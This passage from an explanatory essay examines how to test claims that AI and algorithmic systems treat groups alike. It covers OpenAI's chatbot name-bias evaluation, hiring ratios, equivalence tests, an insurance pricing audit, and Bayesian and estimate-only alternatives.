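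To check the rater, the researchers gave the same publicly available chats to people and to GPT-4o. OpenAI's public summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), reports that the two agreed more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on racial and ethnic stereotypes. GPT-4o also found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender, but this may be partly because it was worse at recognizing them. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answer pairs people rated contained harmful stereotypes. If only one pair in a thousand does, a rater that always said "no" would agree with a perfect judge 99.9% of the time on a random sample.

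The study is best known for the finding that "less than 1%" of differences were harmful, a figure that is easily confused with several others:

| Figure | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | Cases in which the name led to a different answer |
| About 0.1% | All cases, including those in which the name made no difference |
| Up to about 1% | Cases in a single domain, for some older models |
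| Over 90% | Gender ratings on which GPT-4o and the human raters agreed |

If harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of all cases and made up less than 1% of the name-based differences, the name must have changed the answer in at least about a tenth of cases. Most of these differences were presumably harmless, and some users may even like them. For example, when asked to write a story, the models more often gave users with female-sounding names a female main character. But the rater also found harmful stereotypes most often in story writing, so an average over all tasks understates the rate for people who mainly use ChatGPT to write fiction.

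OpenAI's finding on answer quality is a different kind of claim, because *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* reports no statistically significant differences in quality between groups. In the public summary, this became "no difference in overall response quality" and "equally high-quality answers". With so much data, any gap in average quality was probably small, but the way to show that is to publish the confidence interval.

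These results describe models from 2024 and earlier. OpenAI still used a changed form of the method in mid-2026, in the system card (the testing report published with a model) for GPT-5.6. The test now uses more than 600 prompts, chosen because they had produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini, instead of a sample of ordinary traffic. It compares only male and female names, and GPT-4o is still the rater. Because the prompts are meant to be about ten times as hard as normal use, OpenAI divides the score by ten and charts the result as the expected difference in biased answers. A model with harmful differences on 5% of the test prompts would be given a rate of 0.5%.

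The division assumes that a new model stereotypes users on the same kinds of prompts as GPT-4o-mini. If it handles those prompts well but stereotypes users on others, its real rate could be higher than the published one. The 2024 figure of 0.1% is the more direct measurement because it came from a broad sample of actual requests and needed no such conversion, but OpenAI has long since replaced the models tested.

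### A small rate and a large number of people

A rate of 0.1% would mean a million cases in every billion conversations. Critics of the second view conclude from this that no rate is small enough to ignore once a system has enough users. OpenAI doesn't really dispute this. It says that individual users are unlikely to notice these differences but that "even rare patterns could be harmful in the aggregate", and it treats the rate as something to reduce.

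The risk to one user also adds up. Someone who has 1,000 conversations, each with an independent 0.1% risk, has about a 63% chance of at least one harmful difference. That user would see only one of the two answers, so they could not know that a user with another name would have got a different one. In hiring, if a screening tool used by many employers handles 5 million applications from each of two groups, a gap of one percentage point in selection rates means 50,000 fewer are selected from one group.

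The reply is that a parity claim is about whether a model treats groups alike, which a count of harmful differences doesn't measure. Suppose one chatbot has harmful differences in 0.1% of a billion conversations and another has them in 5% of a million. The first produces a million cases and the second 50,000, but the second treats its users far less alike because its rate is 50 times as high. A count also rises whenever a product becomes more popular, even if its behavior doesn't change.

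That reply seems right for the parity claim, but it doesn't mean a developer can disregard the disparity when deciding what to fix. A fix that takes the same work for ten users as for a billion is worth far more in the product with a billion, so the count is the relevant figure for that decision. Severity also matters, and neither the rate nor the count measures it. The same rate of one case in a thousand could apply to unwanted stereotypes in stories or to lost jobs. An evaluator who writes that a disparity is "small" may be entitled to say that the model behaves nearly the same toward both groups, but would need a separate argument to say that nobody is seriously harmed.

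### A small estimate can hide a large disparity

An evaluator has only an estimate of the true gap. If the gap is statistically significant, the upper end of a symmetrical confidence interval is less than twice the estimate, as with the Cambridge gap in facial recognition. The interval for a significant gap of 2 points therefore ends below 4, so someone who considers anything under 5 points unimportant can safely disregard it. If the measured gap is 3 points, the interval could reach almost to 6, so they would need to check its upper end first.

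That protection disappears when evaluators skip the test and look only at the estimate, as people often do with the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 150 men and 41 of 150 women. The ratio is 0.91, above the rule's threshold of 0.80, and the gap is under 3 points. But the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.64 to 1.30, so the data are compatible with a disparity that clearly fails the rule. Even the tool that selected 50% and 40% of 1,000 applicants per group has an interval from about 0.73 to 0.88, so its true ratio could be above or below 0.80.

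With less data, the verdict on many tools depends heavily on chance. If a tool's true selection rate is 30% for both groups and an auditor has 100 applicants from each, the measured ratio will fall below 0.80 roughly three times in ten. With the same sample, a tool whose true rates are 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.70, will pass roughly three times in ten. Employers using either tool could publish the impact ratios that Local Law 144 requires, and readers could not tell bad luck from bias.

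The same problem affects OpenAI's newer test. If harmful differences appeared on 5% of 600 prompts, and each prompt counted as an independent observation, the interval would run from about 3.3% to 6.7%. Dividing by ten turns that into 0.33% to 0.67%. The new range looks more precise only because it has been rescaled, and it doesn't account for uncertainty about whether ten is the right divisor.

*Bringing practical statistical science to AI and predictive model fairness testing* (Lo, Datta and Salami, 2024) makes this criticism of fairness software in general. Many tools rate a model as satisfactory when a metric falls within a set range, although the metric is estimated from a limited sample and a result near the edge of the range could easily have landed on the other side. The paper's remedy comes from drug regulation, where a manufacturer must show that a generic medicine works like the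 original, to within a stated limit, before selling it. Applied to hiring with a limit of 0.80, this approach would require the whole plausible range of the ratio to lie above the limit, and the tool that selected 41 women and 45 men would not pass.

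## Third view: likeness must be shown within a margin set beforehand

Drug regulators usually compare a generic medicine with the original by how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream. Their equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the two products differ by at least the margin, and the company must rule this out with data. For an AI system, the starting assumption is that it treats two groups too differently, so a developer without good data can't claim parity.

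### The method it replaced

Defenders of the difference test suggest counting a non-significant result only if the study was large enough. Drug companies did this in the 1980s. They tested for a difference at the 5% level and, if they found none, estimated whether the study had 80% power to detect a difference as large as the limit. Schuirmann (1987), of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showed in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* that this method can favor less precise studies.

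In his example, the products count as equivalent if they differ by less than 20 units. Two small studies both measure a difference of 10 units, with standard errors of 6 and 2. The imprecise study passes, because its difference is not significantly different from zero and the estimated power is just high enough. The precise study fails because its difference is significant, although it gives much better evidence that the true difference is below 20. Under an equivalence test, the imprecise study fails and the precise one passes.

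The older method also had no fixed error rate. If two products differed by the full 20 units, the chance of wrongly passing them could reach 6% in a very small study and 12% in a larger one, and this maximum approaches 20% as studies grow.

The FDA recommended the equivalence test in 1992. According to its draft guidance *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' averages should usually fall between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical for ratios, since 1 divided by 0.80 is 1.25. The FDA published the final version of the guidance in May 2026.

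### Two tests, one for each end of the margin

The standard equivalence test is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". Let d be the measured disparity, SE its standard error and m the margin, so that disparities between −m and +m count as alike. TOST splits the null hypothesis in two:

- the true disparity is −m or lower
- the true disparity is +m or higher

Each has its own test statistic:

t₁ = (d + m) / SE  and  t₂ = (m − d) / SE

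These are the distances from the measured disparity to the two ends of the margin, in standard errors. To pass at the 5% level in a large sample, both must exceed 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. Small samples need a slightly higher value. Because both tests have to succeed, the p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of their two p-values.

An easier way to apply the test is to check whether the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, lies inside the margin. Rearranging the formulas shows that this happens exactly when both statistics exceed 1.645.

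The 5% test uses a 90% interval, which leaves out 5% at each end. The overall risk of a wrong pass is still at most 5%, because the true disparity can't be at both ends of the margin at once. If it is +m, the first null hypothesis is false, so rejecting it is correct. A wrong pass then requires the second test to wrongly reject its null hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time.

In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger calls this an intersection-union method. He contrasts it with methods in which the risks of the separate tests add up, so that each test needs a stricter level. An evaluator who uses a 95% interval is testing at the 2.5% level, which is legitimate but can change the verdict. In an example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, two groups of 200 people differ in mood by 0.32 points, and the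 margin is 0.5 points. The 90% interval extends to 0.498 and just passes, while a 95% interval would extend to about 0.53 and fail.

### A worked example

The hiring model from the first section selected 300 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women. Suppose that the evaluator had set a margin of 5 percentage points before seeing these figures. The disparity is 30% − 28% = 2 points, and its standard error is

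√( 0.30 × 0.70/1,000 + 0.28 × 0.72/1,000 ) = 0.0203, or 2.03 points

The two statistics are therefore

t₁ = (2 + 5) / 2.03 = 3.45  and  t₂ = (5 − 2) / 2.03 = 1.48

The first test statistic exceeds 1.645, so the data rule out a 5-point advantage for women. The second does not, so the model could be favoring men by 5 points or more, and the evaluator can't say that the model treats the groups alike.

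With ten times as many applications and the same selection rates, the verdict changes:

| | 1,000 per group | 10,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 300 men, 280 women | 3,000 men, 2,800 women |
| Standard error | 2.03 points | 0.64 points |
| 90% interval | −1.3 to +5.3 | +0.9 to +3.1 |
| p-value, difference test | 0.32 | 0.002 |
| p-value, equivalence test | 0.07 | Below 0.001 |
| Verdict, difference test | No significant difference | Significant difference |
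| Verdict, equivalence test | Likeness not shown | Alike to within 5 points |

Under the first view, the model passes with the smaller study and fails with the larger one, and under the third view these results are reversed. The larger study finds a real disparity in favor of men, which the evaluator should report, but it also shows that the disparity is smaller than 5 points.

The calculation needs only the counts and a margin, and Tomek and colleagues offer a free online calculator for common versions of the test.

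### When one side is enough

Sometimes only a difference in one direction matters. A non-inferiority test drops one of the two null hypotheses and checks only whether one group does worse than another by the margin or more. Drug companies use it for a new treatment that is cheaper or easier to take than the old one, since it would be no problem if the new treatment also worked better. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) covers both kinds of test.

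A developer could use a non-inferiority test to check that an update to a voice model hasn't made it noticeably worse for speakers with a Mandarin accent. Passing the test would also support the claim that a hiring tool doesn't put women at a disadvantage of 5 points or more, but not that it treats men and women alike, because the tool could favor women by 20 points and still pass. US employment law protects men as well as women, so an employer would usually want the two-sided test. That test is also safer when people disagree about which outcome is worse, such as whether a group is helped or harmed when police cameras correctly recognize its members more often.

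The evaluator has to choose the direction in advance. In the smaller hiring study, the evidence is strong that men aren't 5 points worse off (t₁ = 3.45), but too weak to show the same for women (t₂ = 1.48). Someone who chose the direction after seeing the data could report that the model passed a fairness test and omit that the test only checked whether men were worse off.

### Three verdicts instead of two

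Failing an equivalence test doesn't show that a disparity is large. Schuirmann states that after one study fails to show equivalence, another study of the same products might still show it. A pass-or-fail rule therefore puts a system with a proven large disparity in the same category as one that nobody has tested properly.

Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) separate the two cases with a procedure that tests at once whether the disparity is below the margin, inside it or above it. The true disparity can only be in one of these places, and they report that the extra tests cost nothing in error rates or power. In an audit, the procedure leads to three verdicts:

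- **Pass:** the interval lies entirely inside the margin.
- **Fail:** the interval lies entirely outside it.
- **Insufficient information:** the interval crosses an end of the margin.

Corsight's software passed because the 3-point gap in correct recognition between Black and White recruits was not statistically significant. With a margin of 5 points, it would instead have received the third verdict, insufficient information, because the 90% interval for the gap runs from roughly 0 to 7 points.

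### An audit of insurance prices

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, turn these verdicts into a full audit procedure and try it on car insurers in Illinois. The audit uses conditional demographic parity, which requires equal prices for customers who differ in group membership but have the same legitimate risk factors. Equal average premiums would be the wrong standard because insurers may charge more for higher risks. The strict form of conditional demographic parity requires the whole range of prices to match, but Huang and Hooker test only the average and assume that the gap between groups is the same at every level of risk.

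Huang and Hooker take their tolerances from existing rules. In 2023 Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a test that a life insurer passes if race is not a statistically significant predictor of the price, or if it is but the gap is under 5% of the average premium. The draft accepts the reasoning of both the first view and the second. Huang and Hooker object that an insurer with little data could pass despite a large disparity, so they turn the 5% into the margin of an equivalence test. They add the 0.80 ratio from employment law, which for prices means a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. An insurer has to meet both tolerances, but any insurer within 5% is also well inside the ratio, so the ratio never changes the result.

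The auditor fixes everything else in advance too, including the legitimate risk factors, the method for standard errors and the sample of customer profiles. The auditor should request all quotes within a short period, in case the insurer updates its model partway through. If the model fails, the auditor looks for the variables responsible and repeats the test within risk tiers and regions. If the verdict is insufficient information, the auditor collects more data or takes another step specified beforehand.

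### Standard errors for an algorithm that never varies

An auditor typically fits a regression that predicts price from group membership and the risk factors. The coefficient on group membership is the disparity, and the residuals are the gaps between actual and predicted prices. The disparity's usual standard error comes from the formula σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the table of customer characteristics and σ² is the average squared residual. The formula treats residuals as random noise with the same spread for every kind of customer.

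Huang and Hooker point out that a pricing algorithm usually has no noise, since the same profile gets the same quote every time. The uncertainty comes from which profiles happen to be in the sample. The residuals are the parts of the price that the auditor's simple model can't reproduce, such as surcharges for particular territories. If minority neighborhoods are concentrated in those territories, the residuals will be larger there, and a single average spread will be wrong.

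The correction uses each residual separately:

(XᵀX)⁻¹ ( Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ · rᵢ² / (1 − hᵢ)² ) (XᵀX)⁻¹

Here xᵢ holds the characteristics of profile i, and rᵢ is its residual. The formula pairs each squared residual with the characteristics of its own profile, so if prices are harder to predict in minority areas, the standard error for the minority coefficient reflects that. The leverage hᵢ measures how strongly an unusual profile pulls the regression toward itself. This pull makes the profile's residual misleadingly small, and dividing by (1 − hᵢ)² compensates. The standard error is the square root of the diagonal entry for group membership in the resulting matrix.

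Economists have used "sandwich" estimators like this one since the 1980s for data with an uneven spread, and Welch's method does much the same when comparing groups. An audit of a fixed algorithm doesn't always need this formula. Huang and Hooker say the usual formula works when the size of the residuals is unrelated to the customers' characteristics. The worked example above needs no correction even if the hiring model is deterministic, because its formula already calculates the spread separately for men and women and treats the applicants as a random sample. If an auditor had every customer's price, the average gap would be known exactly, with no sampling error.

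For the 34 Illinois insurers, the corrected standard errors ranged from 31% smaller than the usual ones to 78% larger. The change was more than 15% for 14 insurers. An auditor can't tell in advance whether the usual figure is too large or too small, so a fixed adjustment, such as adding a fifth, isn't safe.

### The results in Illinois

The data come from a 2017 investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which collected quotes from 34 insurers across 923 zip codes. Every quote was for the same customer, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents, driving a 2016 Toyota Camry. In the 104 zip codes where at least half the residents were not White, the average annual premium was $482, which was 35% more than the $356 average elsewhere. The state's measure of risk was only 12% higher in those zip codes.

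Huang and Hooker adjusted for that risk measure and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. All 34 insurers still charged more in the minority zip codes, by $34 to $158 a year. The 5% margin was $18.51, so all of them failed.

The published intervals are labeled "90%", but they extend only about 1.28 standard errors on each side, which is the width of an 80% interval. Recalculating them from the published coefficients and standard errors doesn't change any verdict. The table gives the recalculated intervals for four of the insurers.

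| Insurer | Extra premium | Price ratio (90% interval) | 5% margin | 0.80 ratio alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | $158 | 1.43 (1.35 to 1.50) | Fail | Fail |
| State Farm Mutual | $92 | 1.25 (1.22 to 1.28) | Fail | Insufficient information |
| Geico Casualty | $64 | 1.17 (1.16 to 1.19) | Fail | Pass |
| Garrison | $34 | 1.09 (1.07 to 1.11) | Fail | Pass |

If the 0.80 ratio had been the only test, 17 of the 34 insurers would have passed, nine would have failed and eight would have had inconclusive results. The choice of margin mattered far more than the choice of standard error, since all 34 would also have failed the 5% test with the usual standard error formula. An ordinary difference test would have flagged every insurer too, so these data don't show that the equivalence test caught anything the older test would have missed.

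### Testing whether a variable stands in for race

The second part of the audit tests for proxy discrimination, in which an insurer doesn't use race but uses a variable that partly substitutes for it. The auditor fits the regression with and without the minority indicator and compares the coefficient on the suspected variable. If adding the indicator changes that coefficient, the original coefficient included some of the effect of race. In the Illinois data, the only possible proxy was the state's risk measure.

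To judge the shift, the auditor needs its standard error. The usual method adds the variances of the two coefficients, as if they came from separate data. But both regressions use the same prices, so the coefficients rise and fall together. The correct variance of a difference subtracts twice their covariance:

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The corrected formula made the standard errors 92% smaller on average. For Metropolitan Property & Casualty, the standard error fell from 0.0245 to 0.0021, so the shift was equal to almost 16 standard errors instead of 1.3. The number of insurers with a significant shift rose from none to all 34. For 16 of them, the shift was also larger than 10% of the original coefficient, the size Huang and Hooker required before flagging an insurer.

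The correction is sound, and an auditor using the usual formula would have missed every case. But the 34 significant shifts do not independently confirm the 34 price gaps. In a linear regression, the shift equals the minority coefficient multiplied by a number that depends only on how the risk measure and the minority indicator are related across zip codes. All the insurers quoted for nearly the same zip codes, so that number is about 0.09 for each insurer, and the proxy test largely repeats the price test.

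The 10% rule also doesn't pick out the insurers with the largest gaps. It flags USAA Casualty, which charged $35 more in minority zip codes, but not State Farm Mutual, which charged $92 more. State Farm's prices depend more on the risk measure, so its larger shift is a smaller fraction of the coefficient.

The rule also compares the estimated shift with 10% without accounting for the estimate's uncertainty, a weakness that equivalence testing is meant to remove. Geico Indemnity's shift of 10.2% has a 90% interval of roughly 8% to 13%, even without counting the uncertainty in the coefficient it is divided by. Because this range includes 10%, the verdict under the three-verdict rule would be insufficient information.

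### What the price gaps leave open

Huang and Hooker use the Illinois results to illustrate the method and don't draw conclusions about any insurer's intent. The data describe neighborhoods, not individual customers, and all the quotes are for one careful driver with excellent credit. The gap for a 19-year-old man with a speeding ticket could be quite different.

The insurance industry raised a more serious objection when ProPublica published its investigation. The Insurance Information Institute argued that the state's risk measure is a poor substitute for each insurer's own estimate of risk. The measure averages losses across companies and covers 2012 to 2014, while the quotes are from 2017. If claims in minority zip codes cost a particular insurer more than the measure indicates, some of the gap in its quotes reflects risk and is legitimate.

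The narrow confidence intervals don't rule out error in the risk measure, because they cover only sampling uncertainty. Unmeasured risk would have to explain almost half of Garrison's $34 gap to bring it within the margin, which seems possible. It would have to explain nearly nine-tenths of Metropolitan Property & Casualty's $158 gap. Unmeasured risk is therefore a much less plausible explanation for the failures at the top of the list than for those at the bottom. A regulator with access to each insurer's claims could settle the question.

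### Is the test unfair to firms with little data?

A small firm, unlike a large one, may have too few applicants to prove that its system treats groups alike, even if it does. With a margin of 5 percentage points and selection rates around 30%, an evaluator with fewer than about 450 applicants per group can't get a pass even if the two measured rates are identical, because the confidence interval for the difference will always extend beyond the margin.

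To make the test easier to pass with small samples, Walter Hauck and Sharon Anderson proposed a version whose p-value is the difference between the two one-sided p-values instead of the larger of them. Schuirmann showed that this version can pass products even when the study can't rule out a large difference in either direction. If the one-sided p-values are 0.44 and 0.40, TOST gives 0.44, but the alternative gives 0.04, and the products pass. Schuirmann thought an inadequate study should have no chance of showing equivalence. That seems right for a parity claim, because a firm with 50 applicants doesn't know whether its system treats groups alike, however good the system is.

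The difference test also creates a worse incentive. Ashiri-Prossner and Benjamini (2022), in *Logistic Regression Equivalence*, consider computerized exams for diagnosing learning disabilities in Israeli higher education. The developer has to decide whether men and women need separate scoring models, and finding a difference costs the developer money. Under a difference test, the developer can avoid that cost by using a smaller sample or cruder measurements, but under an equivalence test both make it harder to show that the groups are alike.

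How much of the objection remains depends on what happens after a verdict of insufficient information. The firm loses little if it only has to stop claiming parity until it has more data, but if the law bans the system until it passes, the verdict has the same effect as a fail, and small firms have a real grievance. An insurer can easily get more data by running thousands more profiles through its own pricing algorithm. An employer that hires 30 people a year can't do the same, although the vendor of its screening tool could pool data from many employers. The burden should fall on whoever can produce the evidence, which is why Huang and Hooker place it on the firm that controls the system.

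### Does a margin permit discrimination?

The other objection is that a 5% margin gives insurers permission to overcharge minority customers by 4%. But a difference test also lets disparities through, and nobody has to state how large they may be or defend that limit in public. With 1,000 applicants per group and selection rates near 30%, any measured gap up to about 4 percentage points is not statistically significant. With 100 per group, the limit is nearly 13 points. This unstated margin widens as the data get worse.

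To pass, a system must also have a measured gap somewhat smaller than the stated margin. In the larger hiring study, the gap would have to be below 3.9 points to pass with a margin of 5. A system whose true disparity equals the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing.

Part of the objection still stands. The larger study passed even though the model selected 200 fewer women than men from equal numbers of applicants, which was a real loss to those women. An insurer that deliberately added 3% to premiums in minority neighborhoods could also pass, because the test measures the size of a disparity and not the reason for it. Passing supports the claim that the system treats the groups alike to within 5 points on the chosen measure. It doesn't show that the remaining disparity is lawful, or that the developer should leave it in place if removing it would be easy.

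## Fourth view: report the size and its uncertainty, and give no pass mark

Some critics want evaluators to publish the measured gap with its interval and leave out the verdict. Many statisticians favor this because any cut-off discards information. For example, a reader who sees only that the larger hiring study passed its equivalence test doesn't learn that the model selected 200 fewer women than men. Other critics have moral reasons, holding either that no disparity is small enough to disregard or that equality is the wrong target.

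### What a cut-off discards

McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, object that a threshold sorts continuous evidence into categories that researchers then read as opposites. They would still allow p-values, but want researchers to weigh them alongside earlier evidence, the quality of the data, the plausibility of the mechanism, and real-world costs and benefits. They think neither a stricter threshold nor checking whether a confidence interval contains zero would help, because both still turn noisy data into a yes or no.

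*Scientists Rise up against Statistical Significance* (Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, 2019) made this case in *Nature*, with more than 800 co-signatories. Their appeal for signatures, *Abandon / Retire Statistical Significance* (2019), says that the comment targets so-called "proofs of the null", and a parity claim based on a non-significant result is one of those. They want authors to discuss both ends of the confidence interval, which they would rename a "compatibility interval". For the smaller hiring study, with 1,000 applicants per group, the report would say only that the model's selection rate was 2 percentage points higher for men, and that the data are compatible with anything from 2 points in favor of women to 6 in favor of men.

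An equivalence test avoids one of these criticisms because it doesn't test the implausible hypothesis that the disparity is exactly zero. But it still has a cut-off. With a 5-point margin, an interval ending at 4.9 passes and one ending at 5.1 fails, although the evidence is almost the same.

### Audits that report estimates

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, treat a fairness audit as a way to narrow the range of plausible disparities. In one test, the disparity is how much better a hate-speech classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones when the comments are about one group than when they are about another. They train small stand-in models that closely match the scores the classifier has given so far. They then search for the stand-ins with the largest and smallest disparities, and use those two values as the ends of the range. The auditor next queries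 the classifier on the comments where those two stand-ins disagree most.

On a classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, this method needed 144 queries to reduce the average error to 0.02, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1. Ordinary stratified sampling needed 5,956. When GPT-4.1-mini guessed occupations from biographies, the method needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748. The range contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the biased classifier, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which the stand-ins resembled less closely.

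Hartmann and colleagues think that a range for the disparity is often more informative than a pass/fail certificate, and that a regulator can apply a test to it afterwards. The auditor still has to decide when the range is narrow enough to stop, so this approach sets a limit on the uncertainty instead of the disparity.

*RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that models give in India, shows how a cut-off can change a comparison between models. It reports the average gap between answers to prompts that differ only in demographic details, and a violation rate at a 10% threshold. Gemini 3 Flash had a smaller average gap than Claude Haiku 4.5 (8.1% against 11.8%) but a higher violation rate (about 25% against 19%). When Claude Haiku 4.5 did exceed the threshold, it probably did so by more. Neither the average nor the violation rate shows this, so a buyer choosing between the two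 models would need to see the distribution of the gaps.

### The region of practical equivalence

Bayesian analysis gives probabilities for the disparity itself, which a p-value doesn't. The psychologist John Kruschke built a decision rule on it that works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a prior, a distribution that describes which disparities were plausible before the study.
2. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data. The result is the posterior, which describes which disparities are plausible now.
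3. The analyst sets a region of practical equivalence, the range of disparities that count as no different from zero in practice. It should be fixed before anyone sees the data.
4. The analyst finds the highest-density interval, usually the shortest range that holds 95% of the posterior probability.
5. If that interval lies wholly inside the region, the analyst accepts that the disparity is practically zero. If it lies wholly outside, the analyst rejects this. Otherwise the analyst withholds judgment.

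Take the smaller hiring study again, with a region from −5 to +5 points and a flat prior, which treats all selection rates as equally likely beforehand. The posterior is centered on 2 points, and its 95% interval runs from about −2 to +6. This crosses the end of the region, so the analyst withholds judgment. The equivalence test didn't show likeness either, but the two methods describe the evidence differently:

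- **Equivalence test (p = 0.07):** if the model's true preference for men were 5 points, about 7% of studies this size would measure a gap of 2 points or less.
- **Bayesian analysis:** given these data and this prior, there is a 93% probability that the true disparity lies between −5 and +5 points.

*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes two approaches to uncertainty in a fairness measure. The frequentist approach, which includes p-values and confidence intervals, describes how the measure would vary over repeated samples. The Bayesian approach describes how it is distributed given the observed sample.

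The 7% and the 93% add up to 100% because, with a flat prior and a reasonably large sample, the probability that the disparity exceeds +5 nearly equals the one-sided p-value. The same conversion works for published audits. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), language models ranked Black job applicants an estimated 0.008 positions lower (95% interval −0.044 to +0.060). The equivalence test used a margin of 0.067 positions and gave a p-value of 0.013. With a flat prior, those figures imply a 98.5% probability that the true difference is within the margin.

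Most buyers would find the probability easier to use, but it depends on the prior. If the hiring analyst instead expects disparities near zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the probability that the disparity is inside the region rises from 93% to 99.8%, and the analyst would now accept equivalence under Kruschke's rule. If the analyst expects a bias of about 5 points toward men, with the same standard deviation, the probability falls to 85%. A developer could get a pass by choosing a favorable prior, so the prior needs as much justification as the margin.

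Another weakness of the rule is that its verdict can depend on the scale used. Etz, Chávez de la Peña and colleagues (2024) show this in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, using an imaginary hamster trained to smell whether cheese is safe. The hamster is right 32 times out of 47, and its owners count anything from 47% to 53% as guessing. On the probability scale, the 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%, so the owners reject guessing. On the odds scale, the interval runs from 1.02 to 3.61 and the guessing region from 0.89 to 1.13. These overlap, so the owners must withhold judgment. The verdict changes because the rule uses the shortest 95% interval, and the shortest interval on one scale isn't the shortest on another. An evaluator who reports a disparity as an odds ratio could run into the same problem.

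The probability that the hamster is guessing is about 2% on either scale, so Etz and colleagues recommend using that probability directly. They also recalculate results from a trial of drug prevention in Australian schools. Its difference test found no significant difference, and Kruschke's rule was undecided after three years. They calculate only a 4% probability that the effect was inside the region, which readers could not have learned from either verdict.

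A region of practical equivalence is a margin under another name, and someone has to choose it. *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis* quotes advice from Kruschke's textbook for cases where the choice matters, which is to report the probability for several widths. For the two hiring studies, with a flat prior, that gives:

| Region, in percentage points | 1,000 applicants per group | 10,000 applicants per group |
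|---|---|---|
| −1 to +1 | 24% | 6% |
| −2 to +2 | 48% | 50% |
| −3 to +3 | 68% | 94% |
| −5 to +5 | 93% | Over 99.9% |

Reporting the size and its uncertainty without a pass mark comes closest to what the statisticians want, since it discards little information and anyone can look up the margin they care about. But a reader with no margin in mind can't tell from the table whether the model is acceptable.

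### If no disparity is negligible

Some critics would reject a 5-point margin even if using it lost no information. In their view, a model that rejects an applicant because of her sex wrongs her, whether it does so to one applicant in ten or one in ten thousand. This objection applies even if the model wrongs only one person, unlike the argument from scale, which depends on how many people a small rate affects.

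US law treats deliberate discrimination similarly. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police sergeant said her department transferred her because she was a woman. The Supreme Court held that she had to show the transfer caused her some harm, but not that the harm was significant.

If each such decision is a wrong, equal averages aren't enough. Suppose a model judges pairs of applications that differ only in the name. In 5% of pairs only the man gets an offer, and in another 5% only the woman does. The selection rates are identical, so the model could pass any equivalence test with enough data, but the name decided the outcome in one pair in ten. A paired-prompt audit, which changes only the sign of group membership, can count these reversals. It also has to measure how often the decision changes when the same prompt is repeated, as gemma3's sometimes did in the pain study.

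### If equality is the wrong target

Other critics accept that a disparity can be too small to matter but deny that it should be measured from zero. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, encountered this dispute when they built a benchmark of 697 scenarios in areas such as hiring, housing and criminal justice. Each scenario has two people with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group and one from a marginalized group. The researchers asked six models who was *likely* to get the better outcome and, separately, who *should*.

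For the "should" question, the paper adopts equal treatment as the target, following US law on disparate treatment and the tradition of audits with matched applicants. It acknowledges that others would choose differently. Supporters of affirmative action may hold that an employer should prefer the marginalized candidate when qualifications are equal. Followers of the philosopher John Rawls may agree, because his difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. The benchmark therefore reports the direction of unequal answers as a score from −1 (always for the marginalized candidate) to +1 (always for the privileged one), and leaves the reader to decide which sign is desirable.

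The main test always listed privileged candidates first, and in hiring and housing it told the models to pick one person. When the researchers reversed the order, every model favored whoever came first in these forced choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of +0.61 on "should" questions, which looks like a strong preference for privileged candidates, may therefore partly reflect the order. After the researchers averaged the two orders in hiring, all six models leaned toward the marginalized candidate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.11. The dispute affects how to read that lean, since a supporter of equal treatment would see a small bias to remove, while a supporter of affirmative action might think it too small.

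For the "likely" question, equal answers may simply be inaccurate, because real employers do discriminate. When the candidates differed by race, GPT-5.5 predicted different outcomes in 2% of scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 in 82%. A parity test on these answers would favor GPT-5.5, although it may have failed to describe a disparity that exists. (The benchmark doesn't score whether predictions are correct, and declining to guess can be reasonable caution.)

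### Someone still has to say yes or no

The usual reply to these critics is that a police force must still decide whether to switch on its cameras, and a hospital must decide whether to buy the software. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) objects that retiring significance leaves such decisions to confidence intervals and ad hoc methods. *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) points out that confidence intervals also require a chosen error level. A buyer who sees an interval of −2 to +6 points and signs the contract has accepted a possible 6-point disparity, even if nobody wrote that limit down.

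This reply only partly succeeds against the statisticians. McShane and colleagues would base regulatory and business decisions on costs and benefits, and they grant that a non-statistical threshold, such as a minimum expected profit, may sometimes be useful. If a fix is cheap, a 20% chance of a serious disparity may be reason enough to make it, even if a difference test and an equivalence test are both inconclusive. If the buyer does need a threshold, the evaluator doesn't have to supply it, and a hospital and a library may reasonably choose different ones. The reply does succeed against an evaluator who publishes an interval and then says the model treats the groups "similarly". That word is a verdict with an unstated margin, and someone who holds this view strictly can't make any parity claim.

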